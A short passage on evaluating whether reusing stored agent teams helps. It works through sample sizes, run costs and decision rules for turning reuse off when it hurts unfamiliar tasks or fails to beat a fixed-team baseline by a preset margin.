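Detecting serious harm takes fewer tasks than confirming a small benefit. If stored teams lower success on unfamiliar work by 20 percentage points and the two versions disagree on 30 percent of tasks, about 60 tasks are enough. Running five setups on those tasks and 400 familiar ones takes 2,300 runs. At 100,000 tokens per run and \$3 per million tokens, one round costs about \$690, plus any human review.

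If stored teams do worse than fresh ones on unfamiliar tasks, the builder should turn off reuse for those tasks by making the retriever return nothing. If no similarity measure can distinguish those tasks from familiar ones, the builder should keep reuse off for all tasks until one can.

The builder should also switch reuse off completely if it doesn't beat the best simple alternative on familiar tasks by the margin set in advance. Suppose that margin is 5 points and the best alternative is one fixed team. Out of 400 familiar tasks, the repository succeeds on 24 where the fixed team fails, and the fixed team succeeds on 20 where the repository fails. The repository is ahead by 1 point, with a 95 percent interval from about −2 to 4. The whole interval is below 5 points, so the builder should use the fixed team.
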